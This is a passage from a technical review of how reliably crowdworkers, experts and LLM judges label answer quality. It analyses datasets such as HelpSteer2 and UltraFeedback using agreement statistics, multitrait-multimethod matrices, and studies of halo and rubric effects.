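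These corrected values are approximate for several reasons. The formula is meant for correlations, but weighted kappa also falls when one source gives higher scores than the other. The lay reliabilities come from all 90 replies, while the comparison with experts covers only 60, which Chi and colleagues chose to include many high and low Endorse scores. The confidence interval for agreement between lay raters on Endorse also includes zero.

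The correction also assumes that the two sources make independent errors. A shared bias, such as a preference for long answers, raises the observed correlation, and the correction raises it further. Choosing a measure of reliability for an LLM judge is another problem. Norman and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen 3 8B, had a reliability of 0.992 when it repeated the same comparisons. But it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though each answer appeared equally often in both positions. Repeating the comparisons can't reveal this bias, because the model makes the same mistake each time.

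### Agreement by attribute in expert fields

An LLM judge may agree with experts on some attributes and not on others. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the MentalAlign-70k dataset. For each of 1,000 mental health conversations, three experts with psychiatric training and four LLM judges rated ten replies, nine written by language models and one by a person. They scored each reply from 1 to 5 on seven attributes.

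Badawi and colleagues averaged each model's scores over all conversations and measured how consistently judges and experts ranked the nine models. The table shows the lowest and highest consistency among the four judges and the range of the experts' average scores.

| Attribute | Consistency with experts | Experts' scores, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.85–0.95 | 3.07–4.51 |
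| Informativeness | 0.86–0.92 | 3.32–4.76 |
| Empathy | 0.84–0.91 | 3.62–4.60 |
| Helpfulness | 0.73–0.90 | 3.20–4.72 |
| Understanding | 0.36–0.87 | 4.07–4.89 |
| Relevance | 0.31–0.73 | 4.08–4.89 |
| Safety | 0.26–0.69 | 4.46–4.96 |

Badawi and colleagues suggest that judges may lack the expertise to assess safety and relevance. But consistency is also lowest where the experts' scores are closest together. Experts gave every model at least 4.46 for safety, so the judges had little difference between models to detect. A set of replies that included some dangerous advice might well produce much higher agreement.

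The good results for helpfulness come from scores averaged over 1,000 conversations, which removes most of the random error. A judge could therefore rank the models well while often misjudging single replies, and reward models learn from labels on single replies. The judges also scored helpfulness 0.43 to 0.75 points higher than the experts did, a gap that the consistency measure doesn't capture. Helpfulness here meant the ability to reduce distress and improve the user's emotional state, so even perfect agreement on this label would be weak evidence about the helpfulness labels in HelpSteer or UltraFeedback, which define the term differently.

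Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) looked at individual answers in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*. They wrote 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health, and collected one answer to each from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answers to questions in their fields, and a GPT-4 judge did so for both fields. Later, ten lay people per field also chose between the answers.

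| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Expert with expert | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

With two options, chance agreement is about 50%, so GPT-4 matched the experts only slightly more often than chance. It matched lay people much more often. Szymanski and colleagues suggest this is because developers train such models mostly on lay people's preferences. They report that the difference is statistically significant, but with only 25 questions in each field, it amounts to four or five questions.

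The experts and GPT-4 also gave reasons for their choices, and these suggest that they judged clarity by different qualities. When asked which answer was clearer, GPT-4 tended to favour more detail, while the experts wanted short, simple and well-organised answers. Some psychologists worried that too much information could confuse or upset a client.

The agreement rates for separate attributes are harder to interpret because each is based on only about ten questions. Each question came with two attribute questions, spread over five categories. On accuracy, GPT-4 agreed with psychologists 80% of the time but with dietitians only 56%. On clarity, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert lowered its agreement with psychologists from 70% to 40%, a drop that could come from just three questions.

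In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025), which introduced JUDGE-BENCH, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues compared 11 LLM judges with human ratings across 20 language tasks. Agreement varied with the property being rated and the human raters' expertise, and they recommended checking a judge against human ratings for each new task. Agreement can also vary widely within one narrow task. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on seven criteria for replies to users showing signs of psychosis, such as whether a reply validated a delusion. The judges' kappas with the human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

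### Correctness

A judge rating correctness needs some way of knowing the right answer. *No Free Labels* tested LLM judges on 1,200 answers that people had labelled, including answers to finance questions such as how different accounting methods report a company's stake in another. According to a summary in *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the judges did poorly on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them a good human-written reference answer greatly improved their agreement with the human labels.

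An LLM judge without a reference answer may be measuring how plausible an answer looks, much like a crowdworker who can't recognise a wrong drug dose. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without references tend to accept too many wrong answers, while judges that rely only on references give low scores to correct answers that the references omit.

Agreement with people's preferences is also a poor guide to how well a judge assesses correctness. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which uses preference labels, but 20th on JudgeBench, which uses labels of objective correctness. It matched 66% of the JudgeBench labels, while the strongest judge matched 96%. If judges make mistakes mainly on questions they can't answer, stronger models should need reference answers less often.

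LLM judges sometimes come close to matching experts. *QuArch* (2025) had 11 experts in computer architecture grade 925 answers as correct, partially correct or incorrect. A Claude model agreed with the expert consensus on 89.4% of answers, while the experts agreed with each other 90.9% of the time. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a consensus is easier to match than a single expert, and the rate between experts counts a disagreement only when one said "correct" and another said "incorrect".

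Judges and people can also disagree about what "correct" covers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The humans and the judge agreed on 88.3% of answers (kappa of about 0.74). In nearly all the disagreements, only the humans accepted the answer. Some of these answers were true but not specific enough for the judge. This resembles the difference between UltraFeedback's truthfulness label, which ignores omissions, and HelpSteer's correctness label, which penalises them.

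*Climate Finance Bench* (2025) found a similar problem with incomplete answers. A human and several LLM judges graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best-performing judge on this three-grade comparison, agreed with the human on 68.7% of answers. Agreement rose to 83.9% when "correct" and "incomplete" counted as the same grade. For a smaller model, it rose from 54.2% to 84.4%. Some increase was expected because merging two grades makes agreement easier, but the size of the increase shows how much the result depends on whether an answer must be complete to count as correct.

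### When more than one answer is defensible

All these measures treat each rating as the rater's one considered opinion. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge under Rating Indeterminacy* that a rater may find several ratings defensible. Forcing the rater to pick one hides this.

Zhang and colleagues give an example that could easily cause this problem. A user asks a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL (database software) server. In one answer, the model describes itself in character as a robust and scalable server. Another answer shows the command prompt that a real server would display. The user could have wanted either, and a rater who thinks so has no good reason to choose one over the other.

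Forced choices can make raters with the same opinions appear to disagree. Suppose two raters have identical opinions about 100 pairs of answers. On 60 pairs, both think the same answer is better. On the other 40, both think either choice is defensible and pick at random. They will agree on about 80 pairs, and if each picks the first answer half the time, kappa will be about 0.6. A researcher might wrongly conclude that they have different standards.

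Two raters' labels can also match when their opinions differ. One rater may find only the first answer acceptable, while another finds both acceptable but happens to pick the first. Allowing ties helps with pairwise choices, but a rater can find both answers defensible without thinking they are equally good. A fuller solution is to let raters mark every rating they consider defensible.

An LLM judge's labels alone may not show a developer where people disagreed, either. Zhang and colleagues tested a common judging prompt on MultiPref and found that the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where people disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they clearly agreed.

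### Noise, taste or a different construct

A developer could accept all this evidence and still merge the labels, arguing that most disagreement is either random error or legitimate differences in taste. More ratings will average out the error, and tastes will differ within any group of raters. Neither would mean that crowds, experts and LLM judges are measuring different things.

Zhang and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that disagreement is mostly random error. They examined samples of pairs where raters disagreed and recorded possible reasons, allowing more than one per pair. In MultiPref, 38% of the disagreements involved length, 20% formatting and 20% an ambiguous request, while only 14% involved factual errors or other faults in the answers. They concluded that factors such as length, complexity or ambiguity influenced more than 75% of disagreements across MultiPref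 and HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues inferred the reasons for disagreement from the answers, but two answers can differ in length without that being why the raters disagreed. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about the reasons, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. They also didn't have the same people rate the same pairs again, the most direct way to measure random error.

Taste explains more of the evidence, but it justifies merging labels from different sources only if those sources have similar mixtures of tastes. Suppose 30% of crowdworkers and 30% of experts prefer short answers. Individuals will disagree, but the two groups' majority "helpfulness" labels will usually match. If 70% of experts prefer short answers instead, the majority labels will often be opposites, even though each person's taste may be legitimate. The experts and GPT-4 in Szymanski and colleagues' study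 seem to have differed in this way about clarity.

The most useful comparison is between disagreement within each source of labels and disagreement between sources. If crowdworkers agree with experts about as well as they agree with each other, and experts agree among themselves no better, there is little reason to suspect that the two groups' labels measure different things. MultiPref allows this comparison because both groups judged the same pairs of answers.

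When the judge in *Beyond Case Law* disagreed with humans, it usually rejected an answer they had accepted. Humans accepted 72% of the answers, so if the judge had made random mistakes at the same rate on all answers, it would have wrongly rejected about 2.6 answers for each one it wrongly accepted. The actual ratio was 12 to 1. More ratings from the same judge wouldn't correct this imbalance, because the judge applied a stricter standard of correctness than the humans did.

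## Whether raters keep helpfulness, correctness and honesty apart

A crowd and an LLM judge can agree about which answers are helpful even if neither distinguishes helpfulness from correctness. Both may give high scores to answers they like, whichever attribute they are asked to rate. To check for this, researchers have to compare each source's ratings of different attributes, as well as different sources' ratings of the same attribute.

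### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a way to test whether measurements keep different constructs apart. Researchers measure several constructs with several methods and put all the correlations into one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. For quality labels, the "traits" are constructs such as helpfulness, and the "methods" are the sources of the labels, such as crowds, experts and LLM judges.

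Suppose that human annotators and an LLM judge rate the same answers for helpfulness and correctness. This invented matrix shows how the four columns of scores might correlate, with reliabilities in brackets:

| | Human helpfulness | Human correctness | Judge helpfulness | Judge correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness | (0.80) | | | |
| Human correctness | 0.45 | (0.80) | | |
| Judge helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.35 | (0.90) | |
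| Judge correctness | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.50 | (0.90) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, sets out Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Applied to this matrix, the main ones are:

1. The reliabilities should be the highest figures in the matrix. Here they are 0.80 and 0.90.
2. Same-named labels from different sources should correlate well. They do, at 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.68 for correctness. This is the convergent evidence.
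3. Those two figures should be higher than the correlations between differently named labels from different sources, which are 0.35 and 0.33. Otherwise the humans' helpfulness scores would predict the judge's correctness scores as well as they predict its helpfulness scores.
4. They should also be higher than the correlations between differently named labels from the same source, which are 0.45 and 0.50. This is usually the hardest criterion to meet, because two labels from one source share that source's habits.

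The matrix passes. Here is one that fails:

| | Human helpfulness | Human correctness | Judge helpfulness | Judge correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpfulness | (0.80) | | | |
| Human correctness | 0.75 | (0.80) | | |
| Judge helpfulness | 0.50 | 0.48 | (0.90) | |
| Judge correctness | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.85 | (0.90) |

Humans and the judge seem to agree a little about which answers are good and hardly at all about what makes them good. Their helpfulness scores correlate at 0.50, and so do their correctness scores, but the humans' helpfulness scores predict the judge's correctness scores almost as well (0.47). Within each source, helpfulness and correctness are also much closer to each other than to the same labels from the other source.

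The contrast is sharper if we put all four columns on a common scale and then subtract each source's correctness scores from its helpfulness scores. The humans' differences correlate with the judge's at 0.62 in the first matrix and 0.13 in the second. A developer with data like the second matrix would have more reason to separate labels by source than by name.

A matrix can also fail the last criterion because one source is noisier than the other. Suppose helpfulness and correctness truly correlate at 0.90 and neither source confuses them, but the humans' reliability is 0.60 and the judge's is 0.95. The judge's two labels will correlate at 0.86 (0.90 × 0.95), while same-named labels from the two sources will correlate at only 0.75 (√(0.60 × 0.95)). Correcting every correlation for unreliability before comparing them removes this problem.

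In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to 56 benchmarks and ran them on 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked them as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, made the rankings more similar than a shared concept did. One measure from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely than the other bias benchmarks. These results are scores for models, not labels on answers, but they show that the problem in the second matrix occurs in practice.

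Studies of LLM judges rarely fill in the whole matrix. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* finds that they have mostly tested convergent validity. *Play Favorites* (2025), for example, reports that human and LLM ratings correlate above 0.4 for helpfulness and for completeness. Without the correlations between differently named labels, a reader can't tell whether the two sources agree about helpfulness or only about general quality. The MentalAlign-70k ratings, in which experts and LLM judges scored the same mental health replies on seven attributes, would be enough to fill in the whole matrix.

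HelpSteer and UltraFeedback can't supply one, because they contain different answers. But they do show how strongly labels with different names correlate within each source.

### Helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

The table shows how each attribute correlates with helpfulness in the two datasets, and how well HelpSteer2's annotators agreed, measured by weighted kappa, at three stages.

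| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement at first | Agreement after improvements | Agreement after final filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | | | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
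| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |

Correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in HelpSteer's helpfulness scores (the square of their 0.8525 correlation). Wang and colleagues found that all four narrower attributes, including correctness, together explained 73.0%, and they took this as a comprehensive account of what makes answers helpful. The other three attributes therefore add only 0.3 percentage points once the correctness score is known.

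In HelpSteer2 the two labels are closer still. At least three annotators rated each answer, and the dataset's creators kept the three ratings that agreed most. If each released score is the average of those three, the formula for the reliability of an average, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, gives this for helpfulness:

$$\frac{3\times 0.791}{1+2\times 0.791}=0.919$$

The result for correctness is 0.920. Correcting the observed correlation of 0.943 for this unreliability gives

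$$\frac{0.943}{\sqrt{0.919\times 0.920}}=1.03$$

If each released score is a single rating instead, the corrected correlation is 1.19. Either way it is above 1, so these data can't distinguish the two labels.

A figure above 1 also suggests that an annotator who overrates an answer's helpfulness is likely to overrate its correctness too. By itself, 1.03 is weak evidence of this, because the margin above 1 is small for averaged scores and kappa is only a stand-in for a correlation. HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer, provides stronger evidence: its two labels correlate at 0.8525. If the errors in the two labels were independent, a correlation that high would require single ratings to have a reliability of at least about 0.85. HelpSteer2's ratings reached only 0.79, even after heavy filtering.

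Errors common to both scores can't fully explain the correlation, though. Even if the errors in HelpSteer2's averaged helpfulness and correctness scores were identical, the underlying qualities would have to correlate at about 0.94 to produce the observed value. This crowd therefore rated helpfulness and correctness as nearly the same quality. The two may still differ more in the answers themselves, because the correction doesn't remove mistakes that all the annotators share.

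### How HelpSteer2's annotators came to agree

The reliabilities in this calculation come from a selected set of ratings. Besides the clearer guidance on awkward cases, *HelpSteer2* describes three changes between the first collection and the rise in agreement on helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706:

- If the first three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more rated the answer. Only the three closest ratings stayed in the dataset.
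- The contractor removed ratings by annotators whom it considered untrustworthy or who regularly disagreed with the others.
- At least two people reviewed each rating, alongside automated checks.

The creators then dropped any prompt where the remaining annotators still differed by more than two points on the helpfulness of either answer. This removed about 10% of the samples and raised agreement to 0.791. Across all stages, they and the contractor discarded about half of all the ratings.

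Clearer guidance could raise agreement by making annotators better at judging helpfulness, but selection can raise it without making anyone better. Suppose five annotators score an answer 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4. Keeping the three closest scores leaves 3, 3 and 4, which narrows the disagreement although nobody has changed their mind. The two discarded annotators may have been careless, or they may have spotted an error that the others missed. We can't separate the effects of guidance, removing annotators and keeping the closest ratings, because there are no published agreement figures for each change alone. Zhang and colleagues' much lower figure of 0.389 for helpfulness probably comes from ratings with less of this selection.

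The final filter removed prompts only because annotators disagreed about helpfulness, but agreement on correctness rose almost as much as agreement on helpfulness (0.078 compared with 0.085). Agreement on complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01. Annotators who disagreed about an answer's helpfulness therefore tended to disagree about its correctness as well. One of them might have lowered both scores because of a factual error, or just because they disliked the answer.

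*HelpSteer2* gives a different reason why the correlation between helpfulness and correctness rose from 0.8525 in HelpSteer to 0.943 in the newer dataset. It says nearly all of the newer answers were coherent, so helpfulness depended more on accuracy. This is plausible, but the newer answers also varied more in quality. The standard deviation of the helpfulness scores rose from 0.98 to 1.27, and a wider spread raises correlations. That alone would have raised the correlation to about 0.92 if helpfulness scores had varied as much at each level of correctness as they did in HelpSteer. Averaging several ratings may account for much of the remaining increase.

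### Helpfulness and honesty in UltraFeedback

Neither HelpSteer dataset has an honesty label, so the evidence on honesty comes from GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts how often helpfulness and another label favour different answers, rather than correlating the scores. It excludes pairs tied on either label, so unrelated labels would conflict in about half of the remaining pairs.

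| Dataset | Label compared with helpfulness | Share of pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | Correctness | 2.7% |
| HelpSteer | Coherence | 6.7% |
| HelpSteer | Complexity | 20.2% |
| HelpSteer | Verbosity | 22.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following | 16.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Truthfulness | 19.2% |

By this measure, GPT-4 separated honesty and truthfulness from helpfulness nearly as much as HelpSteer's annotators separated complexity from helpfulness. The truthfulness result is more surprising because UltraFeedback's helpfulness rubric also depends heavily on accuracy. But the extra information in a long answer can raise its helpfulness score while errors in that information lower its truthfulness score.

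The difference between 2.7% and 19.2% doesn't show that GPT-4 is better than people at telling qualities apart. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored four answers on one attribute at a time, whereas in HelpSteer one annotator scored an answer on all five attributes. Random errors in separate rounds of scoring create conflicts between labels. When an annotator misjudges an answer overall, all its scores shift together, which prevents such conflicts. The answers also came from 17 models in UltraFeedback and from one in HelpSteer.

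Tsoi and Dönmez report correlations between scores that the reward model ArmoRM gave to newly written answers, not between GPT-4's labels. For UltraFeedback's attributes, the correlations with helpfulness range from 0.81 for truthfulness to 0.88 for instruction-following. For HelpSteer's attributes, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.98.

### Halo

Psychologists use the term halo for the effect in which a rater's general impression of an answer influences the ratings of its separate attributes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites Edward Thorndike's 1920 work on human ratings as an early account. Halo is hard to measure because a high correlation between the ratings of two attributes isn't enough to show it. A pupil who argues well may also have good grammar, and an accurate rater should then give high marks for both.

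A large audit of essay scoring tried to separate halo from real ability. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score 977 Portuguese essays written to the standards of Brazil's national school-leaving exam, each on five competencies. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses before collecting any data and measured halo in three steps:

1. A statistical model predicted every score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency.
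2. Subtracting each prediction from the actual score left a residual, the part that the model couldn't explain.
3. Halo was the average correlation between a judge's residuals on different competencies. A positive figure meant that a judge who scored an essay unexpectedly high on one competency tended to do so on others.

The LLM judges' halo averaged 0.264 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli compared them with trained human raters of two sets of English essays, whose halo was between 0.00 and 0.07 on one set and about 0.26 on the other. The judges therefore looked at least as prone to halo as trained people, but the essays, languages and rubrics differed between the two groups.

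Sunkavalli then had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and used one statistical model for everyone:

| | Essay set 7 | Essay set 8 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges, range | 0.07–0.36 | 0.27–0.58 |
| LLM judges, median | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| The two human raters | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli treats this check as replacing the earlier comparison but considers the question open, partly because the check wasn't in the original plan. The figures also depend heavily on the method. The same human raters had halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when the model included only human scores, and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the judges' scores.

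The make-up of the panel may explain much of that jump. With eleven judges and two humans, the model's estimate of an essay's quality mostly reflects the judges' scores. A human who rated an essay higher than the judges did would have positive residuals on every trait, and this would count as halo even if the human was right. The check may therefore overstate the humans' halo and make the judges look better by comparison.

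The audit concerns essays and doesn't cover helpfulness or honesty, but it shows that both human raters and LLM judges are prone to halo. It also shows that raw correlations are a poor way to compare how much halo each group has. Those correlations were 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges on the Portuguese essays and 0.54 to 0.74 for the human raters on the English ones, and Sunkavalli doesn't count them as evidence of halo. Scoring each competency in a separate request roughly halved the judges' halo, so some of it probably came from producing all the scores together.

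### Attributes that collapse into one factor

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found much more overlap between attributes. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Four LLM judges compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The prompt told the judges not to mix the criteria, but the rank correlation between most pairs of criteria, averaged over the four judges, was above 0.93. They call this factor collapse, meaning that the five scores contained little more information than a single score.

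If a single impression drove all of a judge's scores, its scores on the five criteria should predict its overall verdict well. They explained about 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but at most 13% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without its reasoning mode. DeepSeek's five scores may have been similar to one another, but they weren't simply copies of its overall verdict.

Some of the collapse may come from the rubric and the answers. The definition of correctness included following all instructions, even those about style and formatting. The prompt also told the judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. The models in the main comparison ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to a version of GPT-4. Such a weak model is likely to be worse at nearly everything, so even a perfect judge would give it low scores on several criteria. Feuer and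 colleagues also found heavy overlap between criteria in a newer set of models, but that set also mixed strong commercial models with small open ones.

*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier paper led by Feuer, found a less complete collapse on the same benchmark. It applied factor analysis to 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, looking for a small number of hidden variables, or factors, that could produce the observed correlations. A criterion's loading on a factor shows how closely the two are related.

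| Criterion | "Quality" factor | "Accuracy" factor | "Brevity" factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

Correctness, completeness and style scores mostly follow one general factor, but a substantial part of the variation in correctness is separate from it. The loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between correctness and style, which is below 0.93 but still high for two criteria with so little in common. Conciseness was nearly unrelated to correctness, so GPT-4o didn't give every criterion the same score.

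An LLM judge's scores for different attributes can be less correlated than people's scores. *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) compared ratings of the feedback that AI tutors give to students. Several dimensions of quality were correlated in the 200 examples that people rated, but most pairs of dimensions had correlations close to zero in the 2,000 that an LLM rated. The LLM may have kept the dimensions apart better, but correlations are also close to zero when scores are mostly noise or when nearly every example gets the same score.

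### What a coefficient can say about a judge

Feuer and colleagues combined the overlap between criteria with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a judge's scores on different questions rank the models. Alpha was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) objects to treating such coefficients as properties of the judge, because they also depend on the answers.

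Zhu built short answers to science questions, with a known correct verdict for each answer on every item of a ten-item checklist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged the answers. A coefficient closely related to alpha was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts, 4.7% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. A flawless judge would therefore have looked no more reliable than this one. In simulations with the same error rate, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

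Feuer and colleagues used the same benchmark for all four judges, and Zhu accepts that this removes the effect of the answers from comparisons between judges. But the judge with the highest alpha may not be the most accurate, because repeating the same kind of mistake can raise alpha. Zhu doesn't dispute the finding that the criteria collapse into one factor.

The collapse may also partly reflect the answers being judged, since even a flawless judge might find correctness and completeness highly correlated on Arena-Hard Auto. Zhu's remedy is to compute the same coefficient on verdicts known to be correct. For HelpSteer2, that would mean establishing independently which answers were accurate, then checking whether the annotators' helpfulness scores follow actual accuracy as closely as they follow the annotators' own correctness scores. If the helpfulness scores follow actual accuracy much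 less closely, part of the 0.943 correlation comes from the annotators.

### Good answers may be both helpful and correct

All these correlations could appear even if raters keep the labels apart, because good answers tend to be both helpful and correct. Most people who ask a question want a true answer, and a model capable enough to get the facts right can usually follow the request too. HelpSteer's correctness label also covers completeness, which strengthens its correlation with helpfulness.

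HelpSteer2's other attributes give this explanation some support. If annotators had scored everything by general impression, all the attributes should correlate highly, but verbosity hardly correlates with helpfulness. That is only weak evidence against halo, because a higher verbosity score isn't a better one, so liking an answer gives an annotator no reason to raise it. Coherence is a fairer test, since more of it is always better. Its correlation with helpfulness is 0.50, or about 0.62 after the same correction for unreliability. The annotators therefore kept at least one desirable quality partly separate from helpfulness.

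A real similarity between helpfulness and correctness can't explain errors shared by an annotator's two scores. If the scores were close only because the answers were equally helpful and correct, one annotator's helpfulness score should correlate as well with a second annotator's correctness score as with their own. The published figures appear inconsistent with this. If the released scores are averages of three ratings, the correlation is at least about 0.85 within one annotator and at most about 0.79 between two. Anyone with the individual ratings could check this directly. Future projects could avoid these shared errors by having different people rate the two attributes.

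The most likely explanation for the HelpSteer2 scores is that helpfulness and correctness usually occur together and annotators exaggerate the connection. An answer's scores for the two typically differ by less than half a point on a five-level scale, and some of that difference is noise. Whichever effect is larger, a reward model trained on these scores has very few examples of correct but unhelpful answers, or helpful but incorrect ones, to learn from.

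## Experiments that change the rubric or the answer

HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness scores have a correlation of 0.94, but a correlation can't show how much of the overlap comes from the annotators and how much from the answers. An experiment can separate the two. If a researcher puts a false date into an otherwise unchanged answer and its grammar score falls, the rater must be responsible, because the grammar hasn't changed.

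Researchers can also change the rubric and keep the answers the same. The results are harder to interpret, because a rater whose scores change may be applying the new definition correctly. If the scores stay the same, the rater may be ignoring the definition, or the two versions may mean the same thing.

### Rewording or removing the definition

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested whether the wording of a criterion affects LLM judges' scores. (NLG is natural language generation, the writing of text by computers.) They drew on about 300 earlier papers to write five descriptions of each of 11 criteria. For fluency, the shortest description was the question of whether the text was fluent. Longer ones listed faults to look for, such as misspellings and tense errors, or described all five score levels. GPT-3.5 scored the same summaries,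 paraphrases and other short texts using each description.

The five descriptions produced very similar scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 relied mostly on each criterion's name and what it had learned about that name in training. However, scores for different criteria became more alike when the definitions were less detailed, and a definition helped more when the name was uncommon, such as "non-hallucination". When the researchers left out the criterion, GPT-3.5 still marked texts down for bad grammar and contradictions.

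People responded more to the definitions than GPT-3.5 did. Hu and colleagues recruited 40 annotators to judge which criteria a flaw in a text should affect. With more detailed definitions, the annotators agreed more with one another and with the researchers' expectations, and the best set of definitions produced a match in 94.4% of cases. The comparison is only rough, because GPT-3.5 was scoring texts and the annotators weren't.

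If these results hold more widely, a new rubric will change a crowd's labels more than an LLM judge's. An LLM judge that scored "helpfulness" first with HelpSteer's rubric and then with UltraFeedback's might give similar scores both times, although the definitions differ. A crowd and an LLM judge might also give different scores with the same rubric. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites the study as a reason to doubt how well LLM judges follow instructions. The study used old models, though, and current ones may follow definitions more closely.

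Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, measured how much a rubric improves a judge's agreement with people. They used eight datasets with human ratings on 34 criteria in total. One prompt asked the judge only to rate the quality of a response. Another added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", without defining it. The full rubric added a definition and usually a description of each score. The table shows the average correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings.

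| Judge | "Quality" only | Name of criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Naming the criterion raised GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human ratings by 0.054, and the rest of the rubric raised it by 0.001. Murugadoss and colleagues conclude that the model's prior idea of each criterion matched people's ratings well. Another possible explanation for part of the result is that human ratings of different criteria mostly follow one general impression. A judge could then predict all of them fairly well without being told which criterion people were rating. That could easily be why a bare request for "quality" achieved 88% of the full rubric's correlation.

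The averages also hide cases where the rubric mattered. On a set of computer-written stories, the average correlation rose from 0.193 to 0.273 when the judge was given the criterion's name, and to 0.340 when it was given the full rubric. One criterion was logicality, which the dataset defines as how well a story obeys common sense, and a judge is unlikely to guess that from the name. UltraFeedback's "honesty" may be a similar case, because it mostly measures whether an answer is correct and sounds suitably confident.

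Murugadoss and colleagues also tested perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text and requires no instructions. For criteria about writing quality, perplexity had a correlation of 0.51 with human ratings, compared with 0.44 for scores the models gave when prompted. So a measure can agree moderately well with human ratings even when the model has no instructions about what to rate.

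These figures show whether a rubric brought the judge's scores closer to people's, not whether the judge followed it. A rubric could change many scores without changing the correlation. If the human raters didn't follow their own guidelines closely, a judge that did might agree with the raters less.

### Changing the scale

A developer who converts HelpSteer's 0–4 scores to UltraFeedback's 1–5 scale assumes that raters would have put each answer at the same relative position on both. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption by having the same raters use scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They allowed fractions on all three scales so that raters could choose the same relative position on each.

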